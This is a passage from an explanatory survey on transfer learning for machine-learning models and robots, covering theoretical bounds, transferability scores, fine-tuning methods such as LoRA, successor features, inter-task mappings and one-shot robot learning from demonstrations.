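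The lemma compares one policy in two environments, but a developer may also want to know how far the source's optimal policy falls short of the target's. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the difference above. In the example, that limit is 99.5 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. Alam and colleagues give a similar bound that separates the effect of the rewards from the effect of the dynamics. For the same 1% difference, it allows a loss of 396, although the loss can't exceed 100. Such formulas are more useful for showing which kind of difference matters than for predicting how well a robot will do. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from changing what simulators are trained to get right, not from further analysis of the gap.

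### Do the worst cases matter for pretrained models?

All of these results concern the worst case. Most real tasks are unlike the street with odd and even numbers, because images that look nearly the same usually have the same correct answer. The impossibility paper acknowledges that adaptation works in practice, for both animals and machines, and presents its theorems as a reason to look for better assumptions.

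Other researchers make the same reply about particular methods. *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) discusses a theorem about models that adapt by training on their own guesses. The theorem assumes that all classes shift in the same way and that the model trains on its guesses for all the target data, while practical methods use only selected guesses. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, also proved that unlabelled target data can replace much of the labelled source data in some settings. But the total amount of data needed can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions.

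Broad pretraining gives a more general reason for optimism. Training that covered thousands of rooms probably included some with skylights, so the new warehouse is less of a change for the model. A richer set of rules is also more likely to contain one that works in both places, which lowers λ. However, enlarging H can raise the divergence, since more pairs of rules might disagree.

The classical bounds don't explain well why pretraining saves labels. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, note that earlier theories typically limit the error to m^(−α) + n^(−β), where m is the number of pretraining examples, n is the number of labelled target examples, and α and β are positive constants. More pretraining shrinks the first term but doesn't change how quickly the error falls with each target label. In their own theory,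 more pretraining does change that rate. They assume an engineer can obtain a good rule for the target by inserting a small extra network, an *adapter*, into the pretrained model. If better pretraining makes a simpler adapter sufficient, the learner needs fewer target labels.

Their example is a model that recognises beds in photographs and has to recognise them in clip art. If the two kinds of picture differ only by a simple transformation of the features, the learner has to find that transformation and can keep the rest. Experiments with image networks, and with adding vision to language models, supported the idea that larger pretrained models need shallower adapters. But whether a small adapter is enough depends on the correct answers in the target, so nobody can confirm it from unlabelled data. In that respect, assuming that a small adapter is enough is much like assuming a small λ. The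 theory gives good reason to expect a pretrained model to need fewer labels, but not to expect it to need none.

Theories of in-context learning have a similar limit. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves that the loss from a change in task type grows at most linearly with the distance between the pretraining tasks and the new ones. It also cites evidence that models may select a mechanism they already have instead of learning a truly new relation between inputs and answers. The guarantees in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) assume the new tasks lie within the range pretraining covered.

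So pretraining probably makes the helpful assumptions true more often, but it doesn't make them easy to check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goals or the form of interaction change. A warehouse operator can't practically search the pretraining data for rooms and bags like the ones on the bench.

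### Estimating transferability in advance

Developers often have several pretrained models to choose from and would like to know which will transfer best without fine-tuning them all. *Transferability scores* try to answer this by running each model once on some target data:

- *H-score* is high when the model's features separate the target classes well and don't duplicate one another.
- *LEEP* uses the model's old classifier. It records how the old labels go together with the new ones and measures how well the old labels predict the new.
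- *LogME* fits a simple linear model from the features to the target labels and measures how strongly the data support such a model.

These scores can save computer time and some engineering, but a person still has to label target data for all three, so they don't avoid the problem of λ.

There is also doubt about how well these scores work. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, re-examined the usual test, which ranks eleven image models on several datasets. They measured agreement with the true ranking by a weighted form of Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, and gives more weight to the best models. LogME, the best score, averaged 0.57. A fixed list that mostly put larger models first, and did not depend on the target, averaged 0.91.

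The test was easy for the fixed list because the test included large and small versions of the same models, and the large ones nearly always performed better. When Singh and colleagues removed the largest versions, no score predicted transferability reliably across the datasets. Differences between scores were also hard to interpret. On photographs of pets, the same difference of 0.09 in LogME could correspond to an accuracy gap of 0.5% or 2.5%.

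Results from medicine are mixed. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) tested scores on two sets of surgical recordings, using models that recognise the stage of an operation. LogME did well, with a tau of about 0.83 on both sets. TransRate, which estimates how much information the features carry about the labels, had a tau of about −0.19, so it tended to rank the better models lower. A developer who relied on one score without testing it on similar tasks could easily choose the wrong model.

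When some labelled target data is available, it may be better to test candidate rules on it than to predict how well they will do. One algorithm in *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) builds many candidate rules from source data alone and uses labelled target examples only to choose between them. The learner can also discard the source if training on the target examples alone works better. Choosing between existing rules usually takes far fewer labels than training a new one, so a person might label dozens of examples instead of thousands. But if none of the candidates suits the target, testing can only show that they fail, and somebody then has to supply more data or a better source.

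## Choosing what knowledge to carry over

A developer with a good source still has to decide which part of it to reuse. A robot that packs boxes, for example, could bring to a new task the features its network computes from camera images, its policy, its estimates of the reward each action leads to, and perhaps a model of how goods move when the arm pushes them. Each kind of knowledge remains useful after some changes but not others. If a customer starts to care about energy use, the old reward estimates become misleading, but the model's predictions of where a pushed box ends up are as good as before.

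### Weights and features

In most networks, the early layers turn the input into features and the last layer turns the features into an answer. The three main ways to reuse such a network are to adjust every weight (*full fine-tuning*), to train only the last layer (*linear probing*), and to add a small adapter and train that while leaving the original weights unchanged.

The most common adapter is *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. It replaces a weight matrix W with

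W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scale and B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At *rank* 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, which means the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original.

Full fine-tuning was long the default, but it can do worse than linear probing when the new images differ from the training images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten image-recognition tests with this kind of shift. On new images similar to the training images, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On the shifted images, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%. The gap was widest for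 networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%.

The cause is the last layer, which usually starts from random numbers or zeros. Suppose a network estimates a parcel's weight from the number of books and mugs in it, and every book and mug weighs 1 kg. Pretraining has produced a perfect feature, books + mugs, and the new last layer only has to learn the factor v that multiplies it. The factor starts at zero, and the training parcels contain only books.

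Linear probing raises v to 1, which is correct for both books and mugs. Full fine-tuning changes v and the feature together, and with small training steps it ends at v ≈ 0.79 and a feature of about 1.27 × books + mugs. The network's predictions for books are still right, because 0.79 × 1.27 ≈ 1, but it predicts that a mug weighs 0.79 kg. No training parcel contained a mug, so training never adjusted the mug part of the feature to match the new v.

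Kumar and colleagues proved that in simple linear networks this kind of error is present throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. In their experiments, even when they used the shifted test images to pick the best stopping point, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. Training the last layer first and then the whole network did help. In the parcel example, v would already be 1 when full fine-tuning began, so the feature would not change. This two-step method averaged 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on shifted ones.

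The warning applies when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. On a test set that closely imitated the training images, full fine-tuning beat linear probing, 92.3% to 82.7%. It could also do better on shifted images when the pretrained features were poor.

Later work on robots found a similar loss with a different cause. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a policy that had already learned 117 simulated tasks, using about 45 demonstrations for each new task. The longer the policy trained, the worse it became at its old tasks. It also did much worse at the new task when objects moved or the background changed. The network already had a trained output module, so a random last layer can't be the reason. The researchers think the policy overfitted to the few demonstrations.

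Their remedy is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after.

On real robots that learned to wipe a whiteboard and put plates in a rack, the averaged policies had a success rate about 40% higher in unfamiliar scenes than the best earlier fine-tuning methods. Averaging needs no further training or demonstrations, but someone has to choose α. Yadav and colleagues chose it by testing candidates in one altered scene, kept separate from the final tests, which took some extra human work to set up and judge. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) has the same aim but uses a frozen copy of the image encoder beside the one that fine-tuning changes.

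Adapters also leave the original weights intact, and for typical amounts of data they seem to reduce performance little or not at all. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each gives at most 320,000 right-or-wrong signals, and the rank-1 adapter had three million weights to store what it learned from them.

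LoRA needs its own settings. Its best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a first comparison of the two methods on a prompt-safety classification task was inconclusive. With a suitable learning rate for each, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07% over 15 runs each.

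Methods that score equally on a task can still differ in other ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change the weights in structurally different ways. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared six kinds of adapter on mathematics, coding and image generation. Task scores were often similar, but plain LoRA was the most consistent at limiting forgetting. They also reviewed 64 papers that introduced adapter methods. Only seven clearly documented a proper choice of learning rate for both the new method and its main baseline, so claims that one adapter beats another deserve some suspicion. The results on forgetting don't settle whether LoRA avoids the loss that Kumar and colleagues found, because that loss was on shifted versions of the new task rather than on old tasks.

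The choice between these options affects the computing required more than the human work. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more. One server can also hold many LoRA adapters, perhaps one for each of a warehouse's customers. But somebody still has to supply the labelled examples or demonstrations and start the training. Only reinforcement learning with an automatic reward removes the need for examples, but somebody has to build the reward.

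### Policies

If the observations and actions stay the same, a developer can copy a whole policy into the new task and let it continue learning there. *Distillation* is more flexible. It trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the action probabilities of an old policy, the teacher. For each situation s, training reduces

−Σₐ π_teacher(a|s) log π_student(a|s).

In distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher's action probabilities. If the teacher lifts a bag with probability 70% and pushes it with probability 30%, the student's training loss is lowest when it does the same. The teacher's outputs serve as labels, so people don't have to provide them. The student can be smaller than the teacher, or combine several teachers. Actor-Mimic distils several expert policies into one network, then uses that network as the starting point for a new task. The rewards and dynamics may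 differ between the tasks, but the observations and actions must match.

The student can also have different sensors from the teacher, if both sets are available during training. In *Transfer Learning Across Simulated Robots With Different Sensors*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) trained a small simulated robot to drive around a room using eight proximity sensors. A second robot then had to learn the same task from camera images, which was much harder. In one transfer method, they multiplied the two policies' probabilities for each action and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

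If the new robot has no preference between driving forward and turning, and the old policy turns with probability 90%, the robot also turns with probability 90%. If the robot's own policy later gives driving forward a 95% probability, multiplying the two policies' probabilities gives 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for driving forward and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for turning, so the robot drives forward 68% of the time. The old policy therefore guides the robot at first, but what the robot learns can eventually outweigh it. Over three runs, using the old policy's advice only to choose actions seemed to work best, slightly ahead of also training the robot to imitate that advice. The human work here is mostly engineering. The old policy needs its proximity readings throughout the transfer, so a real laboratory would have to fit the robot with both kinds of sensor.

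A developer can also carry over parts of a policy. Taylor and Stone describe a method by Ravindran and Barto in which an agent learns skills in a small task that a person chooses, then reuses them in a larger one. The person also supplies a set of transformations, such as rotations and reflections, and the agent learns from experience which one fits each part of the new task.

A policy's weakness is that it does not store its goal separately. A policy that packs quickly does not show how to pack with less energy, and distilling it only copies the old priorities into a new network.

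### Action values and models of the environment

An *action value*, written Q^π(s, a), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. An agent that knows these values can choose the action with the highest one. Values hold more information than a policy because they also show how much worse the second-best action is. This helps if, for example, a new shelf blocks the best movement.

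The simplest way to transfer action values is to use them as the starting estimates in the new task. Another is *Q-value reuse*, which keeps the old values fixed and learns a correction:

Q(s, a) = Q_source(s, a) + Q_target(s, a).

If the tasks are alike, action values carried over from the old task may need only a small correction. But an action value combines the dynamics and the goal in one number. If the price of energy doubles, the value of every action that leads to using energy changes, and the agent can't tell from the values alone how much of each came from energy.

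A *model of the environment* keeps knowledge of how the environment behaves separate from the goal. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the agent uses it to test possible actions before choosing one. When the goal changes, a person supplies a new reward and the agent plans again with the same model. Taylor and Stone cite an early example from 1997, in which Atkeson and Santamaria transferred a learned model between tasks that differed only in their rewards, improving both the agent's initial and final performance.

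A learned model of the dynamics needs no new demonstrations for a new goal. It fails when the dynamics change, as they do when an agent switches from handling rigid boxes to handling bags. Small errors in the model also add up over a long plan, as the simulation lemma shows, and the agent must plan again for each goal.

### Successor features

*Successor features* are a compromise between action values and a full model. They let an agent work out the value of an old policy under a new goal without planning or further training. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the reward for a step as

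r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

The features φ record what happened in the step, such as the number of parcels packed and the energy used. The weights w set how much each of these matters. "Features" and "weights" mean something different here than in a neural network, since w is a few numbers that describe the goal.

Substituting this into the definition of the action value gives

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ^π(s, a) · w,

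where φ₁, φ₂ and so on now stand for the features at successive steps. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the expectation E. What remains, ψ^π(s, a), is the list of successor features: the total of each feature that policy π can be expected to collect from this point on. The agent can learn these totals in the same way as ordinary action values, because they follow the same kind of recursive equation,

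ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))],

where s′ is the next state.

Suppose a robot has two stored policies. From the start of a shift, the first has expected totals of 8 parcels and 6 units of energy, and the second has 5 parcels and 2 units.

| Weights (parcels, energy) | First policy (8, 6) | Second policy (5, 2) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 8 − 6 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Second |
| (1, −0.2) | 8 − 1.2 = 6.8 | 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 | First |

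Changing the goal requires four multiplications and no training. The two policies are equally good when a unit of energy costs as much as 0.75 parcels are worth, so the manager only needs to know whether it costs more or less than that.

The robot can also do better than choose one policy for the whole shift. *Generalised policy improvement* compares all the stored policies at every step and picks the action with the highest value under any of them:

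π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w.

Suppose the weights are (1, −0.2) and, halfway through the shift, the remaining totals are (3, 4) for the first policy and (3, 1) for the second. The policies' values are then 2.2 and 2.8, so the robot switches from the first to the second.

Barreto and colleagues proved that if the estimated values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. Suppose the robot makes one choice by this rule, then follows whichever stored policy looked best. It does at least as well as any stored policy, since following that policy was one of its options. The same argument applies to each later choice. If the estimates can be wrong by up to ε, the combined policy can fall short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

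They also bounded how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible policy for the new goal. Let w be the new weights, w_j the closest weights for which the agent has stored an optimal policy, and φ_max the largest possible length of the feature vector in one step. Then

loss ≤ 2(φ_max‖w − w_j‖ + ε)/(1 − γ).

If the estimates are exact, the bound follows from comparing policies under both goals. The reward for any step differs by at most δ = φ_max‖w − w_j‖ between the goals, so any policy's total discounted reward differs by at most δ/(1 − γ). The new goal's optimal policy therefore earns at most δ/(1 − γ) less under the old goal than under the new one. The stored policy earns at least as much as that policy under the old goal, and it loses at most another δ/(1 − γ) under the new goal. Its total under the new goal is therefore within 2δ/(1 − γ) of the optimum. The combined policy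 is no worse than the stored one, so the same bound applies to it.

The bound is useful only for goals that are close together. If φ_max and the length of w are both 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. When the old and new weights are 0.1 apart, the bound limits the loss to 20% of that maximum. At a distance of 0.5 the limit reaches 100%, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. The old warehouse policies may still do well for a goal that far away, but somebody would have to test them.

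In the first of two experiments, an agent moved through four simulated rooms and collected three kinds of objects. The objects' rewards changed every 20,000 steps, and each change set a new task. Across 250 tasks, the agent earned more than twice as much reward as a method that reused old policies directly, which earned about twice as much as learning without transfer. In one version, the agent learned its own features from the first 20 tasks and still did well, so a person doesn't always have to write the features.

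The second experiment is a weaker example of transfer without human work. A simulated arm trained to reach four targets also improved at reaching eight others. However, its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the researchers had built in the eight new goals before training started.

The same difficulty arises in the warehouse if the manager now wants fewer breakages and nobody made breakage a feature. The stored totals don't include it, so no choice of weights can express the new goal. Someone has to add the feature, and the robot has to relearn its totals. The weights are easier to set if the new task provides rewards, because the agent can fit them by regression. For instance, if a step with one parcel and half a unit of energy scores 0.5, and another with no parcels and one unit scores −1, the weights must be (1, −1). But a person or a program then has to score the steps.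 Successor features remove the retraining for a new goal that the existing features can express, but not the work of specifying it. They also assume that the dynamics stay the same.

### Mappings between different observations and actions

When a new robot has different sensors or controls from the old one, a standard way to match the two is an *inter-task mapping*, which pairs each observation and action in the target task with the most similar one in the source task. Taylor, Stone and Liu tested this idea in *Keepaway*, a game from simulated robot soccer, in *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning* (2007).

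In the smaller version, three players called keepers try to keep the ball from two opponents. The keeper with the ball observes 13 distances and angles and can hold the ball, pass to the nearest teammate or pass to the second nearest. The reward is the time the ball stays in play. The larger version has four keepers and three opponents, so the keeper with the ball observes 19 distances and angles and has four actions. The fourth action, passing to the third-nearest teammate, doesn't exist in the smaller game.

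The researchers wrote the mapping by hand. They paired the new pass with the pass to the second-nearest teammate, and matched measurements of the extra players with those of the most similar players in the smaller game. A program then copied the learned action values to the new game and filled any gaps with an average. At first, the new team couldn't tell the two longest passes apart and had to learn the difference by playing.

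The table gives the simulated hours of play before four keepers could hold the ball for an average of 11.5 seconds.

| Episodes of the smaller game | Hours in the smaller game | Hours in the larger game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.84 | 30.84 |
| 250 | 0.67 | 16.98 | 17.65 |
| 3,000 | 9.67 | 9.12 | 18.79 |
| 6,000 | 21.65 | 8.56 | 30.21 |

With 3,000 episodes in the smaller game, transfer cut training in the larger game by 70% and total training by 39%. Further practice in the smaller game hardly helped and used up nearly all the savings. The copied values made the team learn faster, but they didn't make it ready to play. After 1,000 episodes of the smaller game, the team initially held the ball for 8.92 seconds in the larger one, not significantly longer than the 8.46 seconds without transfer.

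Part of the saving was due to a poor baseline. The keepers tried a random action 1% of the time. When Taylor and colleagues raised this to 5%, a team without transfer needed only 17.57 hours. At the same rate, a team with transfer from 1,000 episodes of the smaller game needed 12.84 hours in the larger one. Those episodes took 2.75 hours, which brings the total to about 15.6. The overall saving is then roughly two hours of play, which would have to be weighed against the time people spent writing the mapping.

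The method still worked when the mapping was flawed. When the researchers deliberately paired the new pass with holding the ball, the training time after 3,000 episodes rose only from 9.12 to 10.33 hours. It also worked when the dynamics changed. Players with inaccurate passing needed 54.15 hours without transfer, but 24.17 after transfer from players who passed accurately. The method failed when the goal was reversed. Training time increased to 32.94 hours, a case of negative transfer, when the values came from a version of the smaller game that rewarded players for losing the ball quickly.

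A mapping can contain much human insight. In another test, the source was a board game in which a player crosses a grid while avoiding an opponent. The researchers paired moving forward with holding the ball, and jumping sideways with passing. This pairing reduced training in the larger Keepaway game to 18.90 hours, but a person had to recognize what the two games had in common.

Some methods learn the mapping between tasks instead of relying on a handwritten one. They record experience in both tasks and look for measurements and actions that behave alike. One way is to train a model of one task's dynamics, use each candidate mapping to translate recordings from the other task, and keep the mapping that gives the smallest prediction errors. Taylor, Whiteson and Stone (2007), in *Transfer via Inter-Task Mappings in Policy Search Reinforcement Learning*, report that their learned mappings performed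 about as well as handwritten ones.

Matching two tasks is difficult because there can be so many possible pairings. There are 3⁴ = 81 ways to pair the four actions in the larger Keepaway game with the three in the smaller one, but 13¹⁹, or more than 10²¹, ways to pair the measurements. Many methods therefore ask a person for a hint. According to Taylor and Stone, several require someone to supply the action mapping or to group the measurements by object. If a person says which measurements belong to which player and which players are on the same team, only 3⁴ × 2³ = 648 pairings of players remain. A few minutes of human work may replace a very large search, though in all these methods a person also chose the source task.

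Large robot models may make some mappings unnecessary. For example, π0.7 folded laundry on arms for which it had no folding data. Even then, an engineer has to connect the new cameras and motors to the model's inputs and outputs.

### Matching the knowledge to the change

The choice depends mostly on which part of the old task is still valid. When several things change at once, a developer may have to combine approaches, for example by using pretrained features for the images and a mapping between the old and new controls.

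| What changed | What to carry over | What the agent still has to learn | Human work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, slightly | The whole policy, with full fine-tuning or LoRA if it needs correction | Small adjustments | Testing, and some labelled examples if it fails |
| Appearance, greatly | Pretrained features, with the last layer trained first or the old and new weights averaged | A last layer or a limited update | Labelled examples, and a changed scene for testing |
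| Goal, within the recorded features | Successor features and stored policies | Nothing, or the weights if they are unknown | Stating the weights or scoring some steps |
| Goal, outside those features | A model of the environment, or pretrained weights | A new plan or policy | A new reward or demonstrations |
| Dynamics | Features, plus the old policy or action values as a starting point | The effects of its actions | A reward, resets and supervision during trials |
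| Sensors only | The old policy, through distillation or advice | The same behaviour from new observations | Fitting both sets of sensors during training |
| Observations and actions | Action values or a policy, through a mapping | Differences that the mapping misses | Choosing the source, and writing the mapping or giving hints |

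## Teaching a robot a new task with one demonstration or none

Mappings and fine-tuning require human work whenever a robot's body or surroundings change. Walking robots can now often do without either, because they infer what has changed from the results of their own movements. A new task is harder, since a robot can't learn what a customer wants from its own movements. Someone has to describe or demonstrate the task, and in 2026 several companies reported robots that need only a sentence or a single demonstration.

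### Adapting to a new floor or a new body

*Domain randomisation* means training a policy in a simulator while varying physical properties such as friction, load and motor strength. An engineer picks a range for each property. If the real floor's properties fall within these ranges, the policy will probably work there without anyone measuring the floor or recording data on it.

The drawback is that the policy becomes cautious. Suppose half of all floors are dry and half are oily. A fast gait earns 10 on a dry floor and 0 on an oily one, while a careful gait earns 6 on both. A policy that can't tell the floors apart does best with the careful gait, which earns 6. A policy that can tell them apart walks fast on dry floors and carefully on oily ones, and averages 8. In general,

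max_π E[R(π, e)] ≤ E[max_π R(π, e)],

where e is the environment and R(π, e) is the total reward of policy π in it. One behaviour for all floors can't earn more on average than the best behaviour for each floor.

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), short for *rapid motor adaptation*, recovered most of this loss on a four-legged robot. Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the simulator provides 17 numbers that describe the current conditions, including the load, the strength of each motor and the friction. A small network compresses them into eight numbers, z, which the policy uses as it learns to walk by reinforcement learning.

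A real robot doesn't have access to those 17 numbers, so in the second phase another network learns to estimate z from the robot's last half second of states and actions. This is possible because the same command to a leg has a different result on ice or under a heavy load. Training reduces the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the estimate. The true z is available in simulation, so no person has to label anything. During this phase the simulated robot walks using the network's estimates, which are poor at first, so the training data include many stumbles.

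On the real robot, the policy picks an action 100 times a second and the estimate of z changes ten times a second, while the weights stay fixed. In simulated tests with conditions slightly beyond the training ranges, domain randomisation alone succeeded in 62.4% of runs and RMA in 73.5%. A policy that received the true z succeeded in 76.2%, so the estimate provided about four fifths of the improvement possible with the true z. The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and could carry 12 kg, its own weight, although it had trained with loads of at most 6 kg. It managed the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials without a camera.

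People did no training work specifically for the oil or the stairs. They had already chosen the ranges and written a ten-part reward, with a scaling factor for each part. Training took about 27 hours on an ordinary desktop computer.

RMA handles one robot design. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), from the robotics company Skild AI, extended the idea to unfamiliar bodies. A program generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels, and varied their joints, masses and motors. One policy controls them all through a shared list of joints, and each robot uses only the joints it has.

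In training, the policy tries out a robot body for a random number of seconds, with no limit on falls, and then makes a final attempt. Rewards count over the whole period and the policy's memory carries over between attempts, so it gets more reward if it uses the early attempts to identify what kind of body it is controlling. Half a second of memory would be too short for this, so the network can draw on many seconds of experience, about 18 in one configuration.

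The researchers tested LocoFormer on ten existing robots that were not among the generated ones, in 1,000 simulated environments each. The score was the distance covered towards a random goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 straight away and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained specially for each robot averaged 0.99. A policy that received the robot's exact measurements but had only a short memory averaged 0.78. For this kind of problem, a few seconds of the robot's own experience seem to help more than an engineer's description of the robot.

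The trials on real robots were more drastic and involved damage that training had not included. When the researchers locked a knee on a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs within two or three seconds. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before finding a way to walk on what was left. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

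Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot, which is little for 100,000 robots. The human work went into designing the generator, and the researchers warn that this may be hard to do for other skills. A simulator can reproduce legs on rough ground fairly well, but crumpling bags are harder to simulate. LocoFormer's goal was also always to make the robot move as commanded, so the policy only had to work out how.

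### Learning a task from one recording

A person can show a robot a new way to pack a bag by doing it once on camera. The robot then has to work out which parts of the recording matter, because the recording shows human hands, and the bag's position and the lighting will be different when the robot does the job.

Most robot policies have nowhere to keep such a recording, because they react to the current image or the last few. Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, added a memory to a pretrained robot model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The memory is a small network inside the model, and its weights W change at every time step, even during use:

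Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇‖f(Kₜ) − Vₜ‖².

Here f is the small network, Kₜ and Vₜ are two summaries that the model computes from the current step, and η is the size of the adjustment. The rule trains f to produce Vₜ when it receives Kₜ. To read the memory, the model feeds f a third summary, Qₜ, and uses the output.

Suppose the memory is a single weight w that starts at 0, and f multiplies its input by w. If K is 1, V is 2 and η is 0.25, the gradient is 2 × (0 − 2) = −4 and w rises to 1. Another identical step raises it to 1.5. An input of 1 now gives 1.5, which is close to the stored value of 2. The robot's history is therefore stored in the weights, and reading it takes no longer after five minutes than after five seconds. This is test-time training in the sense used earlier, and the updates don't require a person.

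The researchers taught the model to use a recording by pairing videos of people with robot recordings of the same task. The video only changes the memory, and the training error counts only the robot's actions. One task was to assemble a toy circuit in any of 80 configurations. The researchers trained the model on 20 of them, using six hours of robot data. When the robot saw one video of a person building a configuration it hadn't been trained on, it succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, while the comparison models never succeeded. A new configuration took one video instead of a new data set, but only after somebody had spent many hours recording the task.

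Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) describes a robot model that can attempt a new task after one demonstration, with no change to its weights. The model's input holds 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings. Someone records a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, usually with a pair of handheld grippers, and puts it into the input. The robot's own observations fill the rest. On ten short tasks, including handling zips, opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average.

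Generalist had not trained the model to do this. GEN-1.5 learned from continuous stretches of people's activity, and no recording in the training data switched from a demonstration to an attempt. One hypothesis is that the model learned to recognize and continue cycles because physical work repeats itself. The robot can also combine recordings. After one demonstration of unzipping a pouch and another of taking out money, it did both in a row and supplied the movements in between. Each recording has to fit into the 30 seconds, though, so a person couldn't show a ten-minute job this way.

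Generalist also tried fine-tuning the model with only ten *gradient steps*, or adjustments of the weights, on five minutes of data per task, and average success rose to 83%. Robot models have typically needed tens of thousands of steps. The ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that they mostly brought out abilities the model already had. This takes negligible computing, but a person still has to do the task about 50 times and start the training.

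These success rates are well below what the company achieved with more data. In April 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1* reported an average success rate of 99% on servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones, with about an hour of robot data for each task. These tasks differ from those for GEN-1.5, and GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning and human guidance after its pretraining, so the differences between 59%, 83% and 99% can't be attributed to the amount of data alone. Still, a robot that fails two times in five needs someone beside it, which may not be necessary when it fails once in a hundred.

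The GEN-1 tests give some idea of how much pretraining contributed. An earlier model, GEN-0, averaged 64% on the three jobs after pretraining and fine-tuning, compared with 19% for the same model without pretraining.

### Longer tasks from one video

Skild AI also applied in-context learning to manual tasks. *Introducing S1* (Skild AI, 2026) describes a model that trains on episodes in which only a demonstration specifies the task. The demonstration may come from another room, another camera angle or another body. Copying the movements would then fail, so the model has to infer the demonstrator's goal. In one run, the video showed a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water and used that to water the plant.

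The tasks last up to ten minutes and have dozens of steps. They include potting a plant, cooking a pancake and making filter coffee, and Skild AI reports that none of them was in the training data. For the plant, someone spent 22 minutes setting up the scene and six minutes recording one video, and the robot started work five minutes later. The company's figure of 11 minutes from demonstration to execution doesn't include the setup.

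In a controlled comparison, Skild AI trained two policies on the same 100,000 hours of data, one given a video of the task and the other an instruction in words. On unseen tasks, the policy given a video completed 66% of the steps, compared with 9% for the other. The advantage depended on the amount of pretraining. With only 1,000 hours of data, the policy given an instruction did better, by 53% to 43%, on tasks that both had trained on.

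A video contains much more information than a sentence, so the gap between 66% and 9% doesn't compare the two learning methods with equal help. A fairer comparison is between one video and the number of recorded training examples needed to match it. Skild AI fine-tuned the instruction-following policy on up to 2,000 teleoperated episodes of the new tasks, and it took about 380 to match the other policy's result with one video. If an episode takes five minutes to record, that is about 32 hours of work. With 2,000 episodes, or 167 hours at the same rate, the fine-tuned policy reached 86%. A video is therefore far less work for a job that comes up once a month, but a warehouse that packs the same bag all year may still do better to record thousands of episodes.

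The company also tested what happens when the scene changes. It took one familiar task with little variety in its training data and defined five levels:

- L1: the same objects in the same places.
- L2: every object moved at random by 15 cm and turned by 30°.
- L3: every object moved by 30 cm and turned by 45°.
- L4: different objects that serve the same purpose, with height changes of about 15 cm.
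- L5: objects placed so that the robot must do half of its actions with the other arm.

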